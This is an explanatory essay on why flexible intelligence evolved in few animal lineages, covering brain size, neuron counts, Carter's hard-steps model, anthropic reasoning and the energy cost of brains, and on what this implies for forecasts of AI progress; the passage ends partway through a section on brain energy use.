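# Why High Intelligence Rarely Evolved, and What That Says About AI Progress

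## What counts as high intelligence, and how rare is it?

Animal intelligence is the ability to learn from experience and to use that learning to solve problems. Almost every animal with a brain has a little of it. Bees remember which flowers hold nectar, and rats learn their way through mazes. A much smaller group, including apes, crows, parrots, dolphins and octopuses, learns flexibly and solves unfamiliar problems across many kinds of task. High intelligence here means that wider ability. Humans have it too, along with cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what any one person could discover alone.

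Biologists have proposed many reasons why so few lineages became clever and why only one went on to build cities and telescopes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the same facts, since evolution did once produce a human mind and its record might indicate how hard it is to produce one. They disagree about whether machine intelligence is very hard or easy to build, and about whether it will level off or make a leap like the one that separated humans from apes. Which of these conclusions follows depends a good deal on what exactly is rare, and why.

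### Measuring brains and minds

*The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a book chapter on human origins, sorts the evidence into behaviour, artefacts such as tools, and anatomy. The three often disagree, and nobody can observe the behaviour of extinct species.

Brain weight is the simplest anatomical measure of intelligence, but it is a poor one because bigger bodies come with bigger brains. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. A cow's brain is at least 200 times larger than a rat's, according to SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, but cows do not seem any smarter. In the 1890s the Dutch anatomist Eugène Dubois reasoned that the extra tissue ran the extra body, so only brain size beyond what was expected for an animal's body should count towards intelligence.

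His idea became the encephalization quotient (EQ), the usual measure of relative brain size. EQ is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. In mammals, the expected brain mass grows roughly as body mass to the power of two-thirds. A dachshund weighs about 27 times as much as a squirrel, so its brain should be about 9 times heavier, and it is. Humans score highest, at 7.4 to 7.8, while dolphins score around 5 and rats near 0.5. But squirrel monkeys score about the same as chimpanzees, and capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, even though great apes are more flexible thinkers. Elephants score 1.3, the same as camels. Part of the problem is that EQ falls when the body grows and rises when it shrinks, even if the brain stays the same size.

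In the early 2000s the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a quick way to count the cells instead. She hardened brain tissue with formaldehyde, then mashed it with detergent into an even slurry in which only the cell nuclei remained intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few drops and scaling up to the full volume gives the number of cells. A dye that sticks to a protein in neurons shows which nuclei came from neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to one adult male African elephant and reported 257 billion neurons, three times the usual human figure of 86 billion.

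The elephant's total neuron count is a poor guide to its intelligence because 97.5 percent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. The extra neurons there may be used for the trunk or for very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer on which perception, planning and reasoning largely depend, weighs twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in humans.

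Birds have no layered cortex like that of mammals; the corresponding region is the pallium. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, counted 336 million pallial neurons in one hemisphere of the carrion crow, or about 670 million in both. The ostrich, which is not known for high intelligence, has a pallium more than three times heavier, but its 208 million neurons per hemisphere were not statistically different from the carrion crow's total. The crows clearly differed in the associative areas, which receive little direct input from the senses, where they had about twice as many neurons as the ostrich. A total neuron count therefore means little unless we also know where in the brain the neurons are.

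| Species | Brain mass | Relative brain size (EQ) | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 7.4–7.8 | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | 2.2–2.5 | about 8 billion (an estimate) |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 5.6 billion (one animal) |
| Carrion crow | about 5 g (forebrain only) | close to that of apes | about 0.67 billion |

These neuron counts are less certain than they look. The well-known human total comes from four brains, all from men, according to Goriely (2024), *Eighty-six billion and counting*. So small a sample shows only that the average lies between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women used the same method and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Counts for the cortex alone also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2,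 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the lowest individual human count in those studies, 7.2 billion, exceeds the elephant's 5.6 billion, so the human lead over the elephant holds. The lead over whales is less certain. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a single range of 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants, which includes the lowest of the three human averages.

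Crows have perhaps a twelfth of the chimpanzee's neuron count, yet Ströckens and colleagues note that their cognitive skills match those of nonhuman primates. Evidence for a link between neuron count and performance within a species is also mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a 2025 paper on fossil vertebrates, cites research that found a link in guppies from lines with different brain sizes but found none in laboratory mice.

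Researchers also test animals directly, but the tests have problems of their own. In 2014 the anthropologist Evan MacLean and a large consortium compared self-control in 36 species, for example by testing whether an animal would reach around a transparent barrier to get food or bump straight into it. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, and relative brain size predicted them poorly, according to SAPIENS. Parrots complicate this pattern. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that they succeeded in 45 percent of trials on a version of this task with a transparent cylinder, against 96 percent for crows and ravens. The two groups have similar brain sizes and neuron densities and often do equally well on demanding problems, so either parrots have poor impulse control or the cylinder task measures it poorly.

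How intelligent a chimpanzee appears can depend on how a task is presented. *The Evolution of Intelligence* describes a task in which a chimpanzee points to one of two piles of sweets and receives the other, so it gets more by pointing to the smaller pile. Chimpanzees that had learned number symbols succeeded when numerals replaced the sweets, but failed when they could see the sweets themselves.

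*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* observes that no equivalent of an IQ test works across species. Many famous results come from testing a species on its own speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows or food hiding in scrub jays, and might reflect narrow adaptations. Calling a lineage highly intelligent therefore requires evidence from several kinds of test, with brain anatomy as support. This evidence is enough to list the clever lineages but not to rank them.

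### Many clever lineages, one technological one

Six groups appear on most such lists. Among primates, the great apes stand out, though capuchins, macaques and baboons also do well. Dolphins and their relatives live in complex societies and pass on local customs, some of which involve tools. Elephants have exceptional memories, and captive ones learn to use unfamiliar objects. Crows and their relatives are also listed, especially the New Caledonian crow, which makes hooked probes from twigs and leaves. Among parrots, Goffin's cockatoos make several different tools and use them in sequence. The last group is the cephalopods, chiefly octopuses and cuttlefish. One octopus species carries shelters around for later use.

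On the usual view, most of these groups became intelligent independently. Bird and mammal forebrains, for instance, have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, according to *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*. Even a generous count that includes every parrot and squid comes to about two thousand of the roughly 1.5 million described animal species. High intelligence is therefore rare among species, but the number of separate origins matters more, because one intelligent ancestor can leave hundreds of descendant species. Judged by origins, high intelligence is uncommon but has evolved too often to be a fluke.

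Only the human lineage has developed cumulative technology, in which improvements build on earlier ones without apparent limit. Chimpanzees, crows and dolphins all have traditions, and regional differences in New Caledonian crow tools may reflect stepwise improvement of an older design. Neanderthals shared much of our cumulative technology, and nobody knows how far they would have got, but they were so closely related to us that they hardly count as a second origin.

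So we need to explain why both clever animals and cumulative technology are rare, and evidence about one may not bear on the other. The existence of half a dozen clever lineages is some evidence of how readily evolution produces flexible problem solvers, but much weaker evidence about the odds of an industrial civilisation. The single case of technology is also peculiar as evidence because it is subject to an observation selection effect, meaning that only a species like ours could be around to count it.

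### Returns, in animals and in machines

A heritable variant spreads when its carriers leave more surviving descendants than their rivals under present conditions, so natural selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits. Suppose a slightly larger brain would become useful only after another million years of change, once hands or speech had evolved. Its first owners would have the disadvantages of a larger brain without the benefits, and the variant would tend to vanish. Each enlargement on the way to a human brain therefore generally had to be useful at the time.

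The usefulness of greater intelligence depends on marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit of an input such as brain tissue. Two kinds of return are easy to confuse here. The cognitive return is how much the extra tissue improves ability, and the fitness return is how much that improvement raises the expected number of surviving descendants. An extra gram of cortex might sharpen a grazing animal's memory without giving it any more calves.

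In a published chat with fellow AI forecaster Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman put rough numbers on this point. Among people, he said, the reported correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple repetitive labour. He supposed it might be 0.1 or 0.05 for an elephant or an orca, which has no hands, and that the fitness benefit of intelligence would then be 4 to 10 times smaller. He gave no data for the animal figures, and a correlation is only a loose stand-in for a fitness benefit. Even without these numbers, it is plausible that intelligence is worth less to an animal whose body can do little with it.

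Returns matter to AI developers as well. A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. To train it, a computer runs examples or tasks through the model, measures how far the output falls short, changes the values slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Each small step of training is as short-sighted as natural selection, because it responds only to the present error, but developers can pay for years of work that brings in nothing until the end.

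A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of existing models, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. A common form is

error = E + a / C^b

where C is compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. The next cut of that proportion needs ten times as much compute again. This is a falling marginal return, though only on error. The formula leaves open how much a given cut in error adds to what the model can do, and how much anyone would pay for the result, just as a gram of cortex leaves open the number of calves.

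A plateau is a lasting slowdown in capability growth, and it can happen in two ways. Capability may stall while inputs keep growing, because more inputs no longer help. Or inputs may stop growing because money, chips or electricity run short, even though another unit would still have helped as much as before. Similarly, a lineage's brains may have stopped growing because more tissue would have added no ability, or because the animals could not sustain it.

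### Three explanations of rarity

Intelligence may be rare because it is hard for evolution to find. On this view, many animals would have benefited from a smarter brain, but evolving one required unlikely changes that few lineages happened to make. In the extreme case, at least one of those changes is a hard step, a transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time available on a planet. If this is right, AI developers have reason to worry that the design they want may be one among a huge number of useless ones, and that more compute might do little until somebody finds a missing idea.

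High intelligence may instead be something evolution can find but that is seldom worth the energy it requires, as Shulman's elephants suggest. Selection could have produced more intelligence in many lineages but mostly didn't, because the same energy was more useful for muscle, fat or offspring. Its rarity would then reflect animals' limited energy and have little to do with how hard intelligence is to design. That is much better news for anyone building AI, because a company can pay for ability directly, and extra compute need not stop being worthwhile anywhere near the point where extra brain tissue stopped benefiting elephants.

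Alternatively, intelligence may have needed preconditions that appeared late. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* argues that human origins may have involved no hard steps at all. It suggests that the Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and for some of the forms of life that had to precede them, and that humans appeared when they did because the necessary environmental conditions arose one after another. A long wait would then be compatible with quick progress once the conditions were in place. By analogy, AI progress would be slow while some requirement is missing and fast after it is met, though it is hard to know which requirements remain.

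More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones may apply to different animals. The drawbacks of high intelligence might explain the elephant's case, while the late appearance of its preconditions explains ours. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) classify some two dozen hypotheses about human evolution and find no widely accepted unifying one. They argue that many of the supposed rivals answer different questions. Anyone who forecasts AI progress directly from the rarity of intelligence is assuming one of the three explanations without saying so.

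### Testing the analogy

Even a correct explanation in biology may fail to carry over to machines. Three checks, which together make up a transfer test, help to sort the arguments:

1. Does the biological cause have a counterpart in AI?
2. Does the counterpart act in the same way?
3. Does evidence from AI itself agree?

Flight shows how the test works. Birds and aircraft both have wings, so the counterpart exists, and it also acts in the same way. A wing holds up weight by pushing air downwards, and for a given shape and angle, lift grows with the wing's area and the square of its speed, whether the wing is made of feathers or aluminium. Experiments with wind tunnels and gliders confirmed this long ago, so the analogy holds for lift.

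The heaviest living birds that fly are bustards of about 20 kilograms. Flight takes more power per kilogram as a body of the same shape gets bigger, and muscle cannot supply enough for much larger birds. An aircraft's counterpart to muscle is its engine, which delivers far more power for its weight, so the analogy for size fails at the second check. A large airliner takes off at more than 500 tonnes, which confirms that the birds' limit does not apply to aircraft. Someone studying bustards in 1890 could have learned a good deal about wings, but would have set the maximum weight of a flying machine too low by a factor of more than ten thousand.

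## Does rarity mean that intelligence is hard to find?

In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolution's record should encourage anyone trying to build an intelligent machine. Natural selection cannot plan, yet it produced several intelligent lineages, just as it produced flight in birds, bats and insects long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued more simply that since evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably produce it too, and before very long.

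*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two ways to argue from the evolution of human intelligence to the feasibility of AI. The first is that if evolution produced intelligence without foresight, intelligence cannot be very hard to produce, and engineers who plan ahead should manage it too. The second is that researchers could run artificial evolution on fast computers until it produces something intelligent. Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to reach, and our own existence is weak evidence for that assumption.

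### What our own existence can show

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence here is good evidence that evolving it is not that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because any civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, even if only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produced a civilisation. This is the observation selection effect, and how far it weakens Moravec's argument depends on an unsettled question about probability.

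Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people will exist. Heads creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and have not yet seen its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers in some reference class, here the people in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone wakes up in a room either way. If your number is 7, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because a number that low is certain after heads but has only a 1 in 100 chance after tails.

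Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. When you wake up, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads, and seeing the number 7 only brings the odds back to even.

Now put planets in place of rooms. If the reference class is every observer who belongs to a civilisation, SSA leaves easy and hard evolution level, since in both cases all such observers find that their planet produced them. SIA favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it fills far more planets with observers like us. No fossil could outweigh that. (SIA does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, though, since we evolved late and see no aliens.)

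Moravec's premise is thus almost certain under SIA, but SIA also has a consequence that is hard to accept. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who gives any credence at all to an infinite number of observers like us must become certain that infinitely many exist. People who doubt that we can learn about the universe so easily can use SSA instead, and then the details of Earth's history matter.

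### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The Earth formed about 4.6 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will probably end complex life on it in about another billion. Humans therefore appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the available time. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing needs explaining. The time evolution needs and the time a star lasts depend on unrelated processes, so we would expect one to be far longer than the other. If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve than a star lasts, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would have to do so before their time ran out, often near the end. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

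His model assumes that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order. Once step i becomes possible, it occurs at a constant rate λᵢ, so its expected waiting time is 1/λᵢ. For a hard step, this expected wait is much longer than T, the time the planet stays habitable.

In a short interval dt, the chance of step i is λᵢ dt. The chance that the steps occur at n particular moments, in the right order, is therefore about λ₁λ₂···λₙ dt₁dt₂···dtₙ. (An exact formula would include the chance that each step had not happened sooner, but for hard steps this is close to 1.) Adding up all the possible moments between 0 and T gives

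P ≈ (λ₁λ₂···λₙ) Tⁿ / n!

The factor Tⁿ covers every choice of n moments. Dividing by n! keeps only the choices in the right order, since n moments can occur in n! orders.

The same calculation also gives the timing of the steps. On the lucky planets, every correctly ordered set of times is about equally likely, whatever the rates. The steps are therefore spread like n points chosen at random on a line of length T. These points divide the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after the final step.

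If evolving intelligence takes three steps, each with an expected wait of 100 billion years, a planet habitable for 5.6 billion years has about a 1 in 34,000 chance of completing them all. If each expected wait is a trillion years, the chance falls to 1 in 34 million. In both cases, the steps come an average of 1.4 billion years apart on the planets that succeed.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. One successful burglar took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but nobody could tell the other three apart. Similarly, we can learn almost nothing from the dates of hard steps about how hard each one was, although the dates do limit how many there were.

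For Earth, the leftover time is about one billion years and T is about 5.6 billion. Setting T/(n + 1) equal to one billion gives n ≈ 4.6. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter used a window of about six billion years and settled on five steps, or six if life began on Mars. His six are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation. In 1983 he had proposed only one or two steps, because he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's full lifetime of ten billion years.

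These estimates of the number of hard steps are imprecise. If there was only one, it had an 18 percent chance of happening in the last billion years of Earth's habitable period. If there were ten, there was a 14 percent chance that all of them would be finished with at least a billion years left. Neither outcome is very unlikely, so we can use the date of our arrival to rule out hundreds of hard steps, but not to tell whether there were two or eight.

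In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) assumed a fixed list of steps (life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence) and used fossil dates to estimate the rates at which they occur. Their prior, or starting belief, gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. Under that prior, there was an 18 percent probability that the rates would give an Earth-like planet at least a 1 percent chance of intelligence. After they took the dates into account, that probability fell to 0.03 percent.

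The dates affect this result by excluding very short waits. But waits of 100 billion years and a billion billion years fit the dates about equally well, so the weight on extreme rarity depends on where the prior stops. In a three-step version, the prior would have to stop at expected waits of about 40 billion years to leave even 10 percent of the weight on a better than 1 in 10 chance of intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that limit is unrealistically low. They could be wrong, since nobody yet understands the chemistry of early life well enough to say. They also report that SIA would reverse their conclusion.

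### Late arrival without luck

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) accept that the usual candidates fit Carter's model well. Five popular ones (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) came 0.84 billion years apart on average, and each seems to have happened only once. But they argue that neither the spacing nor the apparent uniqueness requires luck.

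An evolutionary step can look unique because the first lineage to take it filled the available niche and shut out latecomers. Or several lineages may have taken it, and all but one died out without leaving recognisable traces. For example, plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a bacterium that an ancestor took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a single event. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had independently done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know it had existed.

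Mills and colleagues explain the timing by conditions on the planet, above all its oxygen level. People need at least 53 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reliably had that much only from about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history so far had passed.

A shortage of oxygen explains why nothing like a human lived two billion years ago, but not why oxygen rose so slowly. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis existed. They concede that if its rise was a fluke, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones, and they do not claim to have refuted Carter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made fast transition rates more plausible but did not rule out extremely slow ones.

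*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two views by keeping the hard steps but adding long delays after some of them, during which the planet changes and the next step cannot yet happen. Watson's best fit for Earth is four hard steps without delays, but two or three with 1.5 billion years of delays, most plausibly photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. Telescopes may eventually help to show whether there were hard steps. If there were none, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old planets where life began, but Watson expects astronomers to find almost none.

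The outcome would matter less for AI than one might expect, because engineers already have electricity and computers and do not have to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell. If life hardly ever begins, minds will be very rare even if they are easy to design. A letter in Inference reports a related objection from the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who doubts that life elsewhere must pass through Earth's transitions at all. Engineers need not follow Earth's route either. The period between the first nervous systems and humans is the part of the evolutionary record most relevant to AI.

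### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Repeated evolution is better evidence than dates of how difficult the steps in that stretch were. Any step our ancestors had to take will appear in our past, however improbable it was. But our existence doesn't require the same step to happen again in another lineage, so a second case is strong evidence against extreme difficulty. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of multicellular life, which evolved more than 40 times and so cannot be astronomically unlikely.

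The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Evolution then produced memory, flexible learning and tool use in both molluscs and vertebrates. The elephant lineage split from ours only about 100 million years ago, long after the crow lineage did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolving the fairly complex brains of such animals from primitive nervous systems probably required no extremely improbable step.

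Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared developing brains in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits that process sensory information do equivalent jobs in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions, which suggests that similar circuits evolved twice. Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other cells, with mammals and reptiles, but that many of the excitatory neurons had diverged. These circuits therefore seem to have been easier to evolve than they would appear if only mammals had them, but both lineages built them partly from inherited components.

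Shared inheritance is a weak point in the argument from convergence. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Likewise, the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had unusually good neurons that could later support large brains. If evolving those neurons took extraordinary luck, every clever animal on Earth shares that luck, and we can't detect it by counting clever lineages.

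Dates might not reveal it either. Hanson's post *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps* separates steps that evolution can retry from "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail at the first attempt. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most living planets, and the first design to appear takes over, good or bad. Evolution would get stuck on planets with a bad design, but would continue without delay on those with a good one, leaving no long gap in the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the hard-steps model cannot detect this kind of dead end. They add that engineers could get stuck similarly, but that people can abandon a design and start again more easily than evolution can.

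It is also uncertain whether a crow's kind of intelligence could ever develop into a human's. Chess programs surpassed the best human players long ago, but nobody could turn their methods into a general intelligence. If the way crow or octopus brains work cannot be extended much further, the repeated evolution of such intelligence is evidence only about how easily that kind of intelligence evolves.

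### Was the last step hard?

Different animal lineages have independently evolved intelligence only up to about the level of crows and apes, so other animals cannot help us rule out an improbable step between ape and human intelligence.

The dates do limit how many such steps there could have been. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If there were five hard steps in all and the last came after that split, the other four should be scattered across 4.6 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the last six million is about 1 in 200. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow at most one hard step since the split. In his slides, Shulman extends the same limit, less confidently, to the whole history of primates.

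Catastrophes might loosen this limit. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie, 2022) reports that if disasters can undo earlier steps, the surviving steps may bunch together. If disasters also harm complex life more than simple life, the steps come faster towards the present. Some of the growth in complexity over the past 500 million years could then include hard steps that earlier counts missed.

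The evidence for even one hard step between ape and human depends partly on when animals first became ready to take it. Suppose the first creature as clever as an ape lived 50 million years ago. A hard step could then have come at any time in the following billion years or so, with about a 1 in 20 chance of coming in the first 50 million. Humans appearing that early would suggest that the step was fairly easy. Watson, however, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, and he counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step. With his starting date, the same calculation gives about 1 in 3, which is little evidence against a hard step. Behaviour does not fossilise, so nobody can say which starting date is closer to the truth.

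The first technological species may prevent others from evolving, so the lack of a second is not necessarily further evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans occupy the niche of dominant toolmaker almost everywhere, and every other member of the human family has died out. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" on other species, though researchers still dispute whether modern humans caused the extinction of the Neanderthals. Even without such interference, a few hundred thousand years is very little time for a rival to evolve.

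Pre-emption cannot explain why no species developed technology like ours before we did, since there was no earlier toolmaker to prevent it. (Mills and colleagues note that the remains of a very ancient industrial civilisation might be hard to recognise, but there is no positive evidence of one.) Their stronger point is that almost every ability behind human technology, from using tools to passing on learned behaviour, exists to some degree in other animals. That makes a single lucky invention less plausible, but an improbable combination of ordinary abilities could still be a hard step. Why culture took off in only one lineage depends partly on how animals learn from one another, which we cannot work out from the dates or the list of clever species.

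### The cost of running evolution again

The recipe reading of Moravec's argument requires a computer that can match the work of natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how powerful that computer would have to be. They left out the evolution of bacteria and started with nervous systems, reasoning that AI developers already have electricity and don't need to reinvent how cells get energy.

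About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, which is a generous estimate, they have 10²⁴ in total, and multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron for one second takes from about one arithmetic operation, in models that lump many neurons together, to about 10¹⁰, in models that represent the parts of each cell in detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time.

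Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year. (Their inputs give a low end of 10³⁴, so the published low end is a thousand times too low unless it includes a reduction they do not mention.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. They concluded that even a century of improvement in computers at the historical rate would not close the gap.

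Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), made a similar estimate, which she called the evolution anchor. She multiplied about 10²⁵ operations per second, for all the nervous systems alive at an average moment, by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, which gives about 10⁴¹ operations. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's range corresponds to totals between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

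Such figures are best read as upper bounds, because much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select for problem solving directly, set tests of gradually rising difficulty, and judge a candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good way to narrow the range.

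The bound fails, however, if Earth was lucky. If only one planet in a trillion produces a civilisation on average, a faithful rerun would need a trillion Earths' worth of computation to have a good chance of success. Animals also evolved in a physical world, whereas a simulation would have to compute their surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the surroundings would need to be very realistic, but if they are wrong, simulating the surroundings could take far more computation than simulating the brains.

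The largest training runs of 2026 use far less compute than any of these totals. Leading developers seldom publish the compute used for their newest models, but their hardware roughly limits it. A data centre drawing one gigawatt, about as large as any now running, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in four months with current chips. Even a generous estimate of 10²⁸ is ten trillion times smaller than Cotra's figure. Yet models trained within that limit write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems.

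### What the success of gradient descent shows

Developers train these models mainly by gradient descent, which makes small corrections and finds the helpful direction of change for each adjustable value separately. Natural selection gets much less information from each trial, because the number of offspring an animal leaves does not show which of its genes helped. Gradient descent should therefore need fewer trials.

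Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, pointed out that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution, not during anyone's lifetime. He urged researchers to invest more in evolutionary methods, though he acknowledged that these had so far added little to the best machine learning. The large advances since then have come mostly from gradient descent, so AI has evidently not needed anything like a full rerun of evolution. The abilities of today's models plainly did not require Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations.

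Evolution's own search may still have been hard. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy stresses to Patel that developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet. He calls this first stage of training "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in. Patel objects that the genome is much too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it must mostly encode a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy largely agrees, but he thinks models learn some general methods of problem solving along with the facts.

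Either way, language models learn from text produced by evolved minds and thousands of years of culture. The compute used to train them does not include the evolution that produced those minds. In terms of the transfer test, training is the counterpart of evolution's search, but it works differently and starts from what humans have already produced. The success of language models is therefore strong evidence that engineers can now build capable systems cheaply, but very weak evidence about how likely the first toolmaking apes were to evolve high intelligence.

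Systems that learn without human examples would make a fairer comparison. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest existing programs without studying any human games. But its designers gave it the rules, including what counted as winning, and each trained version played only one of the three games.

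## What does a large brain cost in energy and time?

A genetic variant that enlarges the brain may arise easily and still die out, because its carriers must feed the extra tissue and live long enough to benefit from it. These demands are the main support for the view that high intelligence is rare because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks.

### When a brain stops growing

An animal has a limited supply of energy, and whatever its brain uses is not available for fighting infection, building muscle or raising young. Suppose a variant shifts a little energy from the immune system to the brain. It will spread if the extra brain tissue adds more surviving descendants than the weaker immune system loses. As the brain grows, though, each further bit of tissue usually adds less, while each further cut to the immune system does more harm. Growth stops when a unit of energy is worth the same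 wherever it goes:

∂W/∂b = ∂W/∂i = ∂W/∂m = ∂W/∂r

Here W is fitness, and b, i, m and r are the amounts of energy that go to the brain, immunity, muscle and reproduction. Each term is a marginal return, measured in fitness. The brain's term is a product:

∂W/∂b = ∂A/∂b × ∂W/∂A

A is cognitive ability. The cognitive return, ∂A/∂b, is the ability gained per unit of added brain tissue, and the fitness return, ∂W/∂A, is the fitness gained per unit of added ability. If the fitness return is low, evolution can stop enlarging the brain even though more tissue would still make the animal much smarter.

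The condition applies only to the last unit of energy. An elephant could not live without its brain, but a slightly larger brain might still help it less than slightly more stored fat. Not every species will be exactly at the balance point, because environments change and useful variants take time to appear.

In an interview with Patel, Shulman gave some idea of how strong the competing demands were in our own species. Infectious disease killed a large share of people for most of history, so energy spent on the immune system often saved lives directly. In a famine, somebody who needed 20 percent less energy was much more likely to survive. Shulman thinks the costs and benefits of greater cognitive ability were closely balanced even in recent history. (Yudkowsky has used the same condition to infer how quickly the returns to intelligence fell as human brains grew.)

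In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik also treat living species as points of balance. They conclude that a correlation between diet and brain size in living species can't show whether the better diet or the larger brain came first, because a better diet can support a larger brain and a larger brain can help an animal find better food. Most of the evidence on the energy and time that large brains require consists of such correlations.

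### What a human brain uses

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 percent of its energy at rest. The brains of other primates use about 8 to 10 percent, and those of most other mammals 3 to 5 percent, according to *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022). Isler and van Schaik put resting energy use at 1,230 to 1,500 kilocalories a day for adults in two foraging populations. The brain uses roughly 250 to 375 of those kilocalories, or 12 to 18 watts.

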